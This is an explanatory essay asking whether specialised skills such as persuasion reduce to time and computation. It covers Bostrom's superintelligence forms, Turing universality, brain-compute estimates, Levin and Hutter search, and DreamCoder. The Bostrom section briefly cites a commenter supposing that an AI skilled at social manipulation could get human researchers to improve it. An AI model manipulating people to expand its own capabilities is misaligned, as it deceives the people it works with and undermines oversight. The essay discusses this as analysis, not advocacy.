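# Whether specialised cognitive abilities reduce to one resource-based measure of intelligence

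## What it would mean for a skill to reduce to time and effort

A specialised ability is a capacity to do well in one kind of task, such as persuading people, proving theorems or finding the way home, that need not come with capacity in others. Psychologists, philosophers and AI researchers disagree about how separate such abilities are. One view is that each depends on its own mechanism. Another is that most are shortcuts, and a mind without the shortcut can still achieve the same result with enough time and effort. Minds would then differ mainly in how much time and effort they have available. If this is right, people, animals and machines might all fit on a single scale of intelligence.

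Social skill is a hard case for the second view because it seems so unlike something a person could work out on paper. Suppose a department is about to vote on changing supplier, and one colleague is undecided. Bruno, who is naturally persuasive, stops her in the corridor and notices within a minute that she worries less about the price than about the extra work for her team. He offers her two of his people for the changeover month, and after ten minutes he has her vote. Agnes, who is analytical and slow with people, would have missed what he noticed. In the same position, she spends four hours over two evenings writing down what the colleague said in earlier meetings, how she voted and who would bear the burden of the change. From these notes she draws up three possible explanations for the colleague's indecision and a question that would tell them apart. She then talks to the colleague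 for ten minutes and also wins her vote.

Agnes has spent a resource, which here means anything a mind spends to reach a result: time, effort, memory, practice, data, computation or helpers. She has also relied on abstractions, which are general concepts or rules that stand for many particular cases and so shorten the reasoning or search a task needs. One example is "People resist changes that burden them", which saves her from considering every colleague she has known.

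*Intermediate Superintelligence*, an essay about AI systems modestly better than people, retells an old puzzle that shows how an abstraction can save effort. Two cyclists start 20 miles apart and ride towards each other at 10 miles per hour each, while a fly shuttles between their front wheels at 15 miles per hour until they meet. The problem is to find how far the fly travels. One can add up its legs, 12 miles for the first and a fifth of the previous leg each time after that, and sum the infinite series to get 15 miles. But the cyclists meet after an hour, so thinking about the time until they meet gives the same answer with one multiplication. The mathematician John von Neumann supposedly answered at once and, when the questioner complained that he must know the trick, replied that he had simply summed the series. If the story is true, he calculated fast enough to do without the abstraction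 that other people need to answer quickly.

### Two claims that are easy to run together

The substitution claim is that a mind lacking a specialised ability can match that ability by using more of a general resource. Agnes's evenings are an example. The measurement claim is that one number, stated for a given amount of the resource, is enough to rank minds.

The claim that time and effort can substitute for skill does not imply that a single number can rank minds, nor does the reverse hold. Agnes might be able to match Bruno at persuasion, and Bruno to match Agnes at checking accounts, if each spent enough hours. Substitution would then hold in both directions, but there would still be no single number for deciding which of them has the better mind. Alternatively, a newcomer might beat both of them at everything, including some tasks that neither could finish in a lifetime. A single number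 could then rank the newcomer first, but the substitution claim would be false.

### Three grades of reduction

Let T_A(x, q) be the least time mind A needs to reach quality q on task x, or infinity if A never reaches it. This time includes everything A does for the task, including finding a method and learning along the way. In the example, x is winning the colleague's vote and q is how well that is done, so support that survives the first objection on Thursday has a higher q than a grudging yes. With A for Agnes and B for Bruno, T_A is 250 minutes and T_B is 10. The exchange rate is the ratio of the amounts of a resource that two minds need to reach the same result on a given task, which here is 25. The same definition works with effort or computation in place of time.

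The weakest reading of "persuasion reduces to time" is that T_A(x, q) is finite for every task, at any quality that some other mind reaches. This is the finite grade. It rules out only abilities that a mind could never match, however long it had, so a method that took Agnes nine hundred years would satisfy it.

The affordable grade also requires that T_A(x, q) be no greater than the time the situation allows. The vote is on Thursday, so Agnes can take four hours but not four months. Some deadlines also arise during the task. If the colleague makes a remark that Agnes did not foresee, she has perhaps two seconds to reply before the pause becomes awkward, and her evenings of preparation help only as far as they happened to cover that remark. Meeting this requirement depends on circumstances as well as on minds, so the same person can meet it in a slow negotiation by letter and fail it in a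 corridor conversation.

The constant-ratio grade requires T_A(x, q) / T_B(x, q) to have the same value c on every task and at every quality. This does not guarantee that A can finish in a practical amount of time, since a mind uniformly a million times slower than Bruno would meet the requirement. But if the ratio is always c, A with c hours can do exactly as well as B with one hour on any task, so c measures how much better B is.

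The idea extends to any number of minds. Choose one mind R as the yardstick and treat its times as the difficulty of each task, d(x, q) = T_R(x, q). Every other mind then has a speed s, and

T_A(x, q) = d(x, q) / s_A, or in logarithms, log T_A(x, q) = log d(x, q) − log s_A.

Under the constant-ratio grade, the time a mind takes on a task depends only on the task's difficulty, which is the same for every mind, and the mind's speed, which is the same for every task. A specialised ability would add a third term that depends on the particular pairing of mind and task, as when Bruno gets through conversations faster than his general speed predicts. The constant-ratio grade is therefore equivalent to the claim that specialised abilities, measured in time, do not exist.

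If the ratio varies between tasks, how much better one person is than the other depends on the task. It may still be possible to rank them. The figures below are invented, and each is Agnes's time divided by Bruno's.

| Pattern | Winning the vote | Checking the accounts | Planning the changeover | What follows |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Constant | 5 | 5 | 5 | Bruno is five times as fast, full stop |
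| Varying, always above 1 | 25 | 2 | 6 | Bruno ranks first, by no particular margin |
| Crossing 1 | 25 | 1/3 | 2 | No ranking until someone weights the tasks |

In the middle row Bruno is ahead on everything, and no choice of tasks could reverse the order. If every pair in a group of minds behaves like this, the whole group falls into a consistent order, because a mind that beats B everywhere also beats everyone whom B beats everywhere. One can then hand out numbers, but they carry only the order, like finishing places in a race without the times. In the bottom row the order depends on task weighting, the choice of which tasks count and how much. Quality can cause a crossing too. Agnes might be the quicker of the two to a passable plan and the slower to an excellent one. (The general factor of intelligence research, which summarises how far scores on different mental tests rise and fall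 together, concerns correlations across people and does not by itself fix any exchange rate.)

Even between minds that differ only in overall competence, the exchange rate should vary from task to task, because large projects have more layers of planning and waste multiplies at every layer. *Intermediate Superintelligence* describes a weak programmer whose plan has twice as many steps as it needs and who takes twice as long over each step, so the project takes four times as long. If a mind uses a times as many parts as necessary at each of k layers, and takes b times as long over each elementary step, its exchange rate is b·a^k. With a and b both equal to 2, that gives 4 for one layer of planning and 64 for five. This mind is worse at everything, so the ranking stays the same across tasks, but the size of its handicap depends on the number of layers. In the extreme case the weaker mind never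 finishes, and the exchange rate is infinite.

### Bostrom's list, and the idea of reach

Much of the recent interest in these questions comes from arguments about advanced AI, and the philosopher Nick Bostrom set out the main positions in *Superintelligence* (2014). Bostrom considers intellects that greatly outperform the best human minds across many very general domains. He describes what such an intellect could do with a list of six capacities rather than a score: intelligence amplification (improving its own or another system's intelligence), strategizing, social manipulation, hacking, technology research and economic productivity. Social manipulation covers modelling people's psychology and persuading them, so it includes the example of the wavering colleague.

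Bostrom gives the list because he distrusts the available scales. He argues that if we learned a future AI had an IQ of 6,455, we would have no idea what it could do, and it might only have tricks for answering intelligence-test questions. The computer scientist Ernest Davis, quoted in the reading-group notes *Superintelligence 8*, makes a related objection to Bostrom's own reasoning. He points out that the much larger growth in brain size before humans appeared brought no comparable gain in power, so a large increase in intelligence need not bring a large increase in what a creature can achieve. Both objections have force against IQ and brain size. They would have less against a number that satisfied the constant-ratio grade, because we would then know that the system could do whatever the yardstick mind does, in a known fraction of the time. We don't yet know whether any such number exists.

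On whether the six capacities are separate, Bostrom thinks that ordinary human talents need specialised neural circuitry as well as general processing power. He points to people with autism who have striking deficits in social cognition but function well elsewhere, and to people with congenital amusia, who cannot recognise simple tunes but are normal in most other respects. Such cases are decent evidence that Bruno's ease with people depends on something other than general intelligence, but they do not show that Agnes cannot get the vote. If she lacks a shortcut that Bruno has, T_A is larger than T_B for some tasks, but it could be twice as large or infinite.

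The machine-learning researcher Neil Lawrence also casts doubt on the separation. In *Machine Learning Futures 6* (2016), a reply to Bostrom, he suggests that humans became individually intelligent because they needed to model one another, and themselves, in order to plan better. On that account, social modelling is close to the root of general intelligence, and an intellect that had everything except social skill would be stranger than it appears from Bostrom's list. Lawrence offers this as a personal belief about evolution, and it gives little evidence about how a machine built differently would have to work.

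Bostrom also distinguishes three ways for an intellect to be superior. A speed superintelligence does everything a human mind can do, only much faster. For example, a simulated brain running ten thousand times faster than a biological one could write a PhD thesis in an afternoon. A collective superintelligence is a large number of smaller minds whose combined performance far exceeds that of anything that exists now. A quality superintelligence is at least as fast as a human and vastly smarter, in the way that humans are smarter than chimpanzees. In *Superintelligence 5*, Katja Grace, who ran an online reading group on the book, compares these to baking a cake faster, baking more cakes, and baking better ones.

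Speed is the form that comes closest to a constant ratio. If Agnes ran at ten thousand times her normal rate, all her pure thinking would speed up by the same factor. Her four hours on the colleague's motives would take about a second and a half, short enough to fit into a natural pause, and an observer would find her plodding hard to distinguish from Bruno's intuition. The ratio would not hold for tasks that have to wait for outside events. The conversation, for example, would still last ten minutes, because the colleague would talk no faster than before.

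Adding more minds or better minds speeds up tasks less evenly than making one mind faster. In Grace's example, one person working at ten times the speed finds a fact on the internet ten times sooner, while ten people searching side by side find it only a little sooner than one. A commenter on the same notes observes that extra speed shortens each task smoothly, whereas an improvement in quality can suddenly reduce the time for certain tasks. For instance, a better approximation algorithm may reach a precision that the old one could not, without helping with other problems.

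Bostrom compares the three forms by their direct and indirect reach. Direct reach is what a system can do with the faculties it already has. Bostrom doubts that the forms have a definite order by this measure, because speed suits long chains of sequential steps, a collective suits work that divides into parts, and quality may solve problems that are for practical purposes beyond the other two. For example, an office building full of hacks might never produce the equal of *In Search of Lost Time*, which one genius wrote. An endnote grants that an average person with unlimited time and scrap paper could in principle carry out any computation that any of these systems could, but sets this aside because what matters is what a mind achieves with finite memory and in reasonable time. A skill may therefore reduce to a finite amount of time and effort without reducing to a practical amount. Grace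 draws a similar line in *Superintelligence Reading Group*, noting that "human-level AI" can mean a machine that matches a person at any price or one that does so at the price of a person.

Indirect reach is what a system can do once it has had time to build whatever it lacks. Bostrom concludes that the three forms have equal indirect reach, because any of them could eventually develop the technology to create the other two. He adds that present-day humanity has the same indirect reach if it will one day create a superintelligence of any kind. He applies this reasoning to social skill, arguing that an AI good enough at amplifying intelligence can develop the modules it is missing, "including empathy, political acumen" and whatever else is left out of the common picture of an advanced AI as a clever but socially inept nerd. An immature system might well fit that picture.

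Equal indirect reach is a fairly weak form of the substitution claim because it puts no limit on how long the substitution may take. Bostrom acknowledges this when he explains that a system's absolute level of capability hardly matters above some minimum threshold, provided there are no competing agents, since a system without rivals can take as long as it needs. Time does matter for Agnes, who has until Thursday and may have someone on the other side talking to the same colleague.

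It also changes what gets substituted. If Agnes practises until she reads people as Bruno does, or sends Bruno in her place, she has obtained the specialised ability without showing that reasoning can replace it. The argument also doesn't single out reasoning as the resource into which everything else converts. A commenter on *Superintelligence 8* points out that a system superb at social manipulation could get human researchers to improve it, and that one good at hacking or making money could do the same with funds and ordinary social skills. Similarly, Bruno, who is hopeless with accounts, can match Agnes at them by persuading her to check them for him.

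## The argument that any mind can do any task given enough time

Bostrom's remark that an average person with unlimited time and scrap paper could carry out any computation goes back to the mathematician Alan Turing, who worked when a "computer" was a person doing sums. *On computable numbers, with an application to the Entscheidungsproblem* (Turing, 1936) breaks that person's work into its smallest steps. The person writes on squared paper and can take in only a few squares at a time, just as nobody can tell at a glance whether a row of nines has fifteen digits or sixteen. There are finitely many symbols, and the person has finitely many "states of mind". The symbols in view and the current state of mind determine the next step, which is to change a symbol or look at a nearby square, and perhaps to enter a new state of mind. A machine with one internal setting for each state of mind could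 do the same work.

Written notes can replace even the states of mind. Turing imagines a worker who does one step at each sitting, then leaves a note explaining how to do the next step and write the next note. With the note to follow, the worker can forget everything between sittings.

Turing also showed that one machine can imitate all the others. Its tape starts with a coded description of another machine, and it uses this description to produce whatever that machine would have produced. A person imitating this universal machine needs to learn only one set of rules, whatever the task.

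1. Agnes, with pencil and paper, can follow the rules of a universal machine.
2. A universal machine, given the right description, can carry out any computable procedure.
3. When Bruno persuades someone, his brain carries out a computable procedure that turns what he sees and hears into what he says.
4. So Agnes, given a description of Bruno's brain and a record of what he would have seen and heard, can work out what he would say.

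Turing's paper supplies the first two steps, but the third is a claim about brains. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson (2011), in *Why Philosophers Should Care About Computational Complexity*, gives an argument that supports it without any neuroscience. Two people can exchange only a limited amount of information before one decides that the other is conscious, and Aaronson generously allows 10^20 bits. Imagine a table that lists every possible conversation up to that length, along with the second person's next reply in each. The table would not fit in the observable universe, but it is finite, so a machine could in principle look up the replies. The third step is therefore fairly safe. However, if such a table is enough to make an ability computable, we learn very little about how hard persuasion is from knowing that it is computable.

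### Deutsch's universal explainers

The physicist David Deutsch, a founder of quantum computing, extends the argument from calculation to thought in general. In *David Deutsch*, an interview with Dwarkesh Patel, he argues that brains can run any computable program, so "all hardware limitations on us boil down to speed and memory capacity", and people can extend both by using computers. He applies this even to someone born without the part of the brain needed for love or for mathematical insight. That part exchanges electrical and chemical signals with the rest of the brain, he reasons, so a device that computed the same signals could replace it. (Such a device would give Agnes the specialised ability itself rather than a substitute, as would practising until she reads people as Bruno does.) As for software, Deutsch holds that people are universal explainers, able to come to understand anything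 that has an explanation.

Patel's main challenge concerns differences between people. In a survey he cites, 21 to 24 per cent of Americans had such low literacy that they could not total a bank deposit slip. Deutsch says that these people, leaving aside those with brain damage, could have invented the theory of quantum computing, because a group that large must be short of software rather than hardware. He compares them to a man who would like to speak Mandarin but will never want it enough to learn it. Patel objects that identical twins raised apart have very similar IQ scores, with a correlation of about 0.8, which suggests a hardware difference. Deutsch answers that something nobody has measured, such as how adults treat a child at a certain age, might produce the correlation. It might, but an unspecified cause can explain away almost any result. The twin evidence would in any case do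 limited damage to his position on hardware. If people inherit differences in speed and memory, some may be unable to learn quantum computing in a lifetime but might still manage it in a thousand years.

### What the simulation would cost

How long Agnes would need depends on how much computation a brain does. Carlsmith (2020), in *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?*, consulted more than 30 experts and compared several estimation methods. He measures computation in floating-point operations, each of which is one addition, subtraction, multiplication or division of two numbers in a form like scientific notation. Carlsmith finds it plausible that 10^13 to 10^17 operations per second would be enough to match what the brain does, a range that comes from estimates based on the brain's mechanisms. He thinks it more likely than not that 10^15 is enough, and sees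 a chance of under 10 per cent that more than 10^21 is needed.

There are about 3.16 × 10^7 seconds in a year. If Agnes does one operation per second without stopping, a second of Bruno's brain activity takes her 10^15 / (3.16 × 10^7) years, or about 32 million years.

| Operations per second of brain activity | Time by hand for one second | Time by hand for Bruno's ten minutes |
|---|---|---|
| 10^13 | 320,000 years | 190 million years |
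| 10^15 | 32 million years | 19 billion years |
| 10^17 | 3.2 billion years | 1.9 trillion years |
| 10^21 | 32 trillion years | 19 quadrillion years |

The universe is about 14 billion years old, so on the central estimate Agnes would still be working on the conversation today if she had started at the Big Bang. The last row is worth including because *Comments on "The Singularity is Nowhere Near"* discusses an estimate of 10^21 by the researcher Tim Dettmers, who considers even that too low. One operation per second is also generous to Agnes, since multiplying two eight-digit numbers by hand takes minutes. However, Carlsmith's figures are for amounts of computation that would be sufficient, and the same behaviour may be possible with less.

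These figures set an upper limit on the exchange rate. If Agnes can simulate Bruno, she needs at most about 10^15 times as long as he does on any thinking task. But her exchange rate on the vote was only 25, so she did not do anything like simulating him in her two evenings. A limit of 10^15 also allows the rate to be 2 on one task and a billion on another, so the argument doesn't support the constant-ratio grade.

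The arithmetic is much less daunting for a computer. Carlsmith notes that in 2020 a chip costing about $10,000 could already do roughly 10^14 operations per second. He adds that matching the brain would also take enough memory and the right software, which "may be very hard to create".

### Five objections

The need for software points to the most serious gap in the argument, which is that following a procedure is much easier than finding one. In an online discussion of Bostrom's book, one participant imagined giving a monkey a ridiculously fast universal computer. The monkey would know that it wanted bananas, but not how to use the computer to get them. Agnes is in a similar position, since nobody has given her a description of Bruno's brain. The best reply is that she can search for a procedure by following another one, such as trying every possible program in order of length until one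 works. But the search may take far more computation than running the program it finds. Aaronson credits the mathematician Gil Kalai with observing that an efficient program for human conversation might exist and still take an exponential amount of computation to find. Agnes would also need some way to test the candidates, and she cannot try a thousand openings on the same colleague. She also cannot calculate what the colleague said at a meeting for which she has no notes, however long she spends.

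People also make mistakes, and a long calculation gives them many opportunities. If Agnes gets 5 per cent of her steps wrong, her chance of completing even 100 steps correctly is 0.95^100, or about 0.6 per cent. One participant in the same discussion had emulated a Turing machine in a class and concluded that even a massive team would struggle. But repeating each step and accepting the majority result is a good answer to this objection. With three attempts, the error rate falls from 5 per cent to about 0.7 per cent. With 43 attempts, it falls below one in 10^17, low enough to give her a 99 per cent chance of completing 10^15 steps without a mistake. Multiplying the work by 43 makes little difference when the task already takes that many steps. This assumes that her errors are independent and that she counts the votes correctly. If she misunderstands multiplication, she will get the same wrong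 answer 43 times, and she needs a different method of checking.

Memory is a more familiar limit. Turing's answer is that Agnes can write down on paper whatever she cannot hold in her head, but some tasks would require a vast amount of paper. Carlsmith mentions a brain simulation by the neuroscientist Eugene Izhikevich for which the connection strengths alone would have filled 10,000 terabytes. At 3,000 characters to a sheet, Agnes would need about three trillion sheets, a stack reaching most of the way to the Moon, and she would have to fetch the right sheet at every step. Izhikevich did not have enough storage either, so he regenerated the simulated brain's anatomy at each time step instead of storing it. Computation can often replace memory in this way, but it adds to the time.

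Deadlines are harder to get around. Deutsch concedes that some conversations depend on the speed of computation, and Agnes has two seconds to answer an unexpected remark. A fast enough computer would solve the problem, but she would then be using more computation rather than more time. Without one, she can prepare answers beforehand. If the colleague might say any of 20 things at each turn, and each calls for a different answer, Agnes has 8,000 sequences to prepare for if the colleague speaks three times, and about ten trillion if she speaks ten times. Aaronson's giant table is this strategy carried out in full. Preparation works in real life because most of the sequences are very unlikely, or similar enough for one answer to cover many of them.

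The ten trillion sequences are an example of exponential growth, which is Aaronson's main reason for thinking that computability is the wrong question. Computer scientists usually call a method efficient if the number of steps grows no faster than some fixed power of the problem's size n, such as n², and inefficient if it grows exponentially, like 2^n. Multiplying two n-digit numbers by the school method takes about n² steps. Checking every possible proof 1,000 symbols long would take about 2^1000 steps, and the universe would decay into black holes and radiation long before anyone finished. Aaronson argues that a difference in quantity this large amounts to a difference in kind, like the difference between reading a 400-page book and reading every possible 400-page book.

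This objection rules out giant tables and blind search, but it doesn't apply to simulating Bruno, because simulating his brain for a conversation twice as long takes only about twice as much work. Aaronson sees no compelling evidence that a program needs exponential resources to converse like a person, and points out that nobody could prove it with present mathematics even if it were true. Many exponentially hard problems, such as factoring enormous numbers, are also irrelevant to differences between minds because, as far as anyone knows, they are hard for everybody, including Bruno.

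The important cases are those in which one mind has a short method and another has only a long one. Aaronson's example is the pigeonhole principle, that 1,001 pigeons cannot fit into 1,000 holes with at most one in each. A person sees this immediately. A standard program for solving logical formulas will start trying arrangements of pigeons, and mathematicians have proved that large classes of such programs need exponentially many steps. The ratio of the program's time to the person's then grows without limit as the number of pigeons increases, unless the program changes its method, for instance by simulating the person.

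### Whether quality is only speed

The discussion of Bostrom's book also considered whether a higher-quality mind is simply a faster one. If a human can solve every computable problem by imitating a Turing machine very slowly, then a "quality superintelligence" would seem to be a mind that solves the same problems radically faster. The reply was that more speed shortens every task evenly, while higher quality can sharply cut the time a particular task takes. For example, someone might want to divide a network into two parts so that the number of links between them is within 15 per cent of the maximum. A method that guarantees only a result within 20 per cent may be no use at any speed, while a slightly better method does it at once.

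Another participant pointed out that an improvement in method can look like an increase in speed. Suppose a search that took n² steps now takes n log₂ n. The new method is about 100 times faster on 1,000 items and about 50,000 times faster on a million. A processor 100 times as fast would have made the original search 100 times faster in both cases. Speed can also produce quality. For example, running more clinical trials with a fixed design can give results as reliable as those from a cleverer design that adapts as results come in.

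Quality can often be expressed as time, but the extra time needed to match a better method can vary even between a small and a large version of the same task.

### Hassabis and LeCun

The Decoder's *Yann LeCun calls general intelligence "complete BS"* reports a public argument in December 2025 between two leading AI researchers about whether human intelligence is general. LeCun, then Meta's outgoing chief AI scientist, said on a podcast that general intelligence does not exist and that human intelligence is highly specialised. He gave the example of chess, which people play badly because they lack the speed and memory to explore the tree of possible moves. Fast Company's *Is the quest for artificial general intelligence misguided?* (2025) reports his view that humans are very good at social interaction, and that they seem general to themselves only because they cannot imagine the problems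 they are unable to grasp.

Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, replied that LeCun was "just plain incorrect" and was confusing general intelligence with universal intelligence. Hassabis granted that any finite system must specialise to some extent, as the "no free lunch" theorems about learning imply. But he argued that a general system can, in theory, learn anything computable if it has enough time, memory and data, and that the human brain is approximately a Turing machine. He thought it more remarkable that people invented chess with brains that evolved for hunting and gathering than that the world champion Magnus Carlsen falls short of perfect play.

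LeCun and three co-authors replied a few weeks later in *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (Goldfeder, Wyder et al., 2026). They doubt that the brain is even approximately a Turing machine, but mainly argue that it would make little difference if it were, because people with finite memory, time and attention can handle "only a tiny sliver of possible problems". They argue that Carlsen is good at chess only by human standards, since it is not particularly difficult to write a program that beats him. In *Learning Abstractions* (LeCun and Manyika, 2026), LeCun makes the related point that early AI researchers believed they could solve any problem by search until they found that the search was usually intractable.

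The two sides are mostly discussing different versions of the reduction. Hassabis defends a version that requires only that a human could do the task eventually. Goldfeder and colleagues reject a version that requires the human to do it within an actual lifetime or game. They can both be right, since Carlsen could carry out a chess program's instructions by hand but would lose on time before he had worked out a move. Neither side defends a third version, in which the ratio between the resources two minds need is the same for every task. LeCun's examples count against that version, because a being that is excellent at conversation and poor at chess would have very different ratios to a chess computer on the two tasks.

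The weakest argument in the reply by Goldfeder and colleagues starts from the fact that people can represent only an infinitesimal fraction of all possible functions (rules that assign an output to each input). But as Aaronson explains, almost all functions on the whole numbers are uncomputable, so even an ideal computer with unlimited time and memory could compute only an infinitesimal fraction of them. This limit therefore does not show that people fall short of generality in Hassabis's sense. Chess is better evidence, because a machine can do what people cannot do in the time allowed.

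### Ideas that might be closed to some minds

There may also be ideas that some minds can never grasp. The philosopher Colin McGinn calls a mind cognitively closed to a property if its ways of forming concepts cannot lead it to understand that property, and he suspects that human minds are closed to whatever connects the brain with consciousness. Jerry Fodor argued that there are likely to be thoughts that a mind with a definite innate structure cannot think. The astrophysicist Martin Rees has speculated that some aspects of reality are beyond us, as quantum theory is beyond a chimpanzee.

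In his book *The Beginning of Infinity*, Deutsch rejects the idea that some explanations are beyond human understanding. The forum discussion *David Deutsch on Universal Explainers and AI* opens with the passage. He argues that if we lack speed or memory, computers can supply it, as pencil and paper already do. If we lack something that no computer could supply, he argues, then part of the world has no explanation, and believing that is "tantamount to an appeal to the supernatural". The second half of the argument is not convincing. Chimpanzees cannot understand quantum theory, yet it is not supernatural, so there could equally be things that humans cannot understand but that other minds can explain. To rule this out, Deutsch needs the further claim that humans, unlike chimpanzees, have crossed a threshold beyond which they can understand anything that has an explanation. Participants in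 the discussion doubted this claim because people cannot wipe and reload their brains, so the innate structure of language or perception might constrain them permanently. They added that the lack of known examples is poor evidence against such limits, because nobody can give an example of an idea that no human can think of.

Another participant observed that carrying out a computation is different from understanding it. In kindergarten he could have learned to perform every step in a piece of Boolean logic, but he would have had no idea why he was doing it and could not have worked it out again if he forgot. Similarly, after 19 billion years of arithmetic, Agnes would have the sentence that wins the colleague's vote but might have no idea why it works. That would count against Deutsch's claim that people can understand anything explicable, but not against the finite grade, which depends only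 on whether she can get the result.

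## How search and abstraction turn time into skill

Agnes has to find a procedure that matches Bruno before she can follow it. If she tries every possible program in turn, the first might never stop. In 1973 the computer scientist Leonid Levin avoided this problem with universal search, which runs all the programs side by side.

### Levin's universal search

*The Fastest and Shortest Algorithm for All Well-Defined Problems* (Hutter, 2002) describes a simple version of Levin search. The first program gets every second step of the available time, the second gets every second step of what remains, and so on, so the programs run in the order 1, 2, 1, 3, 1, 2, 1, 4. No program can stop the others from making progress. In Levin's own version, a program of l bits gets a fraction 2^−l of the time, so each extra bit halves its share. No program may be the beginning of another, which keeps the shares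 from adding up to more than the whole. The searcher checks each answer a program produces and stops at the first one that passes.

Suppose that the right program is 20 bits long and takes 1,000 steps, including the check. It gets about a millionth of the time, so the search takes about a billion steps. In general, if a program p of length l(p) solves problem x and gets through the check in t_p(x) steps, then

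T_search(x) ≤ 2^l(p) · t_p(x).

This holds for every program that works, including the best one, even if nobody knows which that is. The factor 2^l(p) stays the same as the problem gets bigger. If answers are quick to check, Levin search therefore bounds ratios that would otherwise grow without limit, as in the pigeonhole example.

The logarithm of the bound is the program's length plus the logarithm of its running time. Levin's complexity, written Kt, is the smallest value of this sum among all programs that produce a given answer y:

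Kt(y) = min [ l(p) + log₂ t(p) ].

In the example the sum is 20 + 10 = 30, and 2^30 is about a billion. Adding one bit of length increases the search time as much as doubling the method's running time does. Schaul, Togelius and Schmidhuber (2011), in *Measuring Intelligence through Games*, use the same sum to grade the environments in a proposed intelligence test, and point out that it weights length exponentially more heavily than time. Search is therefore good at finding short, slow methods but bad at finding long, quick ones. Bruno's method for dealing with people is probably long and quick, since it seems to draw on a lot of detail about how people behave but takes him only a minute to use.

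If so, the ceiling is too high to help Agnes much. Simulating Bruno by hand would take her about 10^15 (roughly 2^50) times as long as he takes. Blind search would be faster only if his method could be written in fewer than 50 bits, about six characters of text.

Lucky guesses don't make a search faster on average. In *AI Agents as Universal Task Solvers*, Achille and Soatto (2025) consider someone looking for an unknown string of n bits who guesses the first k and searches through the rest. The search is 2^k times shorter, but the guess is right only once in 2^k attempts on average, so the expected work is unchanged. They also show that following one promising approach at a time to its end can be a mistake, because a few very long dead ends can make the average time infinite. It is better to divide the time between several approaches, as a mathematician does when setting aside a difficult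 proof and coming back to it later.

### Hutter's theorem and its constants

Hutter found a method without the large multiplying factor. It spends 10 per cent of its time going through all possible proofs, looking for any that show that some program solves the problem within a stated time. Another 10 per cent goes on calculating what those stated times come to in the case at hand. The remaining 80 per cent goes on running whichever proven program currently has the best time. For any program p with a provable time bound t_p,

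T(x) ≤ 5 · t_p(x) + d_p · (time to calculate t_p(x)) + c_p.

The second term is usually minor on large problems, because a bound such as 2n³ is easy to calculate. So on a large enough problem, the method takes at most about five times as long as the fastest program that anyone could prove correct. This is the closest mathematical result to the constant-ratio grade, because the same factor of about five applies to every well-defined task.

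But c_p includes the search for the proof, and it doubles with every extra bit of the proof's length. For a proof of 1,000 bits it exceeds 10^300 steps, so the factor of five would matter only on problems that take longer than that. Hutter calls the bounds on these constants "tremendous". He says that the theorem "does not help at all" with poorly specified problems, and "get her to vote for the new supplier, and in a way that lasts" is poorly specified. One detail of the method does carry over to ordinary thinking, which is that a searcher who remembers the proofs already found has to do most of the c_p steps only once, however many cases of the problem come up later.

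### What a new concept saves

The length of a program depends on the language it is written in. Theorists can often ignore this, because changing from one general-purpose language to another alters every length by at most a fixed number of bits. But 20 extra bits can make the search for a program take about a million times as long.

Suppose Agnes has 16 basic moves to plan with, and the only plan that works is a sequence of ten moves. Choosing one of 16 moves takes 4 bits, so the plan takes 40 bits, and there are 2^40 sequences to try. Trying them all at one a second would take about 35,000 years. Now suppose she learns 16 new concepts, each standing for a useful combination of moves, and can express the same plan in four items. Each item now takes 5 bits, because there are 32 to choose from, but the whole plan takes only 20. At the same rate, she can try every four-item plan in about 12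 days.

| Vocabulary | Items in the plan | Bits | Longest search at one trial a second |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 basic moves | 10 | 40 | 35,000 years |
| 16 moves and 16 useful concepts | 4 | 20 | 12 days |
| 16 moves and 16 irrelevant concepts | 10 | 50 | 36 million years |

Achille and Soatto state the general rule that shortening the description of a solution by Δ bits makes the search 2^Δ times faster. They give the example of mathematicians turning a sequence of steps they use repeatedly into a named theorem, such as the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality. The name shortens later proofs and makes people more likely to think of using the result. Hints speed up search in the same way. Ten well-chosen bits of advice make a search about 1,000 times faster, so one remark from Bruno might save Agnes an evening.

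In the last row of the table, the concepts don't fit the task. They add to the choices at every step without shortening the plan, so the search takes 1,024 times as long. Concepts that make someone quick at one kind of task can therefore make them slower at another, unless they can tell which ones are relevant.

DreamCoder, a program that learns by writing programs, shows the same effects in practice. Ellis, Wong and colleagues (2020) gave it 109 training problems about lists of numbers, each with 15 examples of inputs and correct outputs. DreamCoder repeats three steps. First it searches for programs that solve the problems. Then it adds fragments that the solutions share to its vocabulary. Finally it trains a neural network, partly on problems it has made up itself, to predict which vocabulary items a new problem is likely to need. The new vocabulary makes solutions shorter, and the network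 offsets the extra searching that comes with having more items to choose from.

DreamCoder first learned to filter a list, then used filtering to find the largest number, then used that to find the nth largest. It could then sort a list by taking the largest number, the second largest and so on. This program needs only five function calls, and DreamCoder found it in under ten minutes. Written in the original vocabulary, the same program has 32 calls, and Ellis and colleagues calculate that brute-force search would take more than 10^72 years to find it. Given ten minutes per problem on a separate set of 108 text-editing problems, DreamCoder solved 3.7 per cent before learning and 79.6 per cent afterwards.

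### What finding the concept costs

Agnes's 12 days don't include the time she needs to find the new concepts. Suppose it takes 20 bits to specify them, and she can recognise a good set only by solving the whole problem with it. She then has to try each of 2^20 sets of concepts with each of 2^20 plans, which makes 2^40 trials and again takes 35,000 years. But if she can recognise a good set before she has the plan, she can do one search after the other, which takes about 24 days in total.

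Most of the benefit of abstraction therefore depends on having some sign of progress before the end. Even signs that are mostly misleading can greatly shorten a search, as Orseau, Hutter and Lelis (2024) show in *Exponential Speedups by Rerooting Levin Tree Search*. In their example, a search runs through 100 successive two-way choices, with 2^100 possible endings. Halfway down, 1,000 points carry a clue, but only one of them leads to the solution. Finding all the clues and then exploring below each in turn takes about 1,001 × 2^51 steps, which is over 500 billion times fewer than 2^100.

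DreamCoder gets its signs of progress from easier problems. A fragment that keeps turning up in their solutions is probably worth naming, whether or not the hard problem has been solved. Learning the concepts for one subject typically took about a day on 20 to 100 processors. Starting from a much barer language, DreamCoder took about five days on 64 processors to solve 20 elementary programming tasks and rebuild the standard tools of one style of programming. These times are tiny compared with 10^72 years. But the researchers chose the training problems and made sure that DreamCoder could solve some of them from the start. Someone facing a single hard problem, with no easier related problems to practise on, might not be able to make progress this way.

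People also have to decide when to stop looking for a solution and start looking for a concept. Aenugu (2026), in *Mathematics for and by Human Cognition*, argues that the limits of human memory push them towards concepts. If someone can consider only ten things at a time, a million separate items are unmanageable. Sorted into groups of ten, and groups of groups, they take about six choices among ten. (This works only if the label on each group shows whether the wanted item is inside, which is another sign of progress.) A new concept r is worth looking for when

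expected cost of finding r + cost of solving the problem with r < expected cost of carrying on without r.

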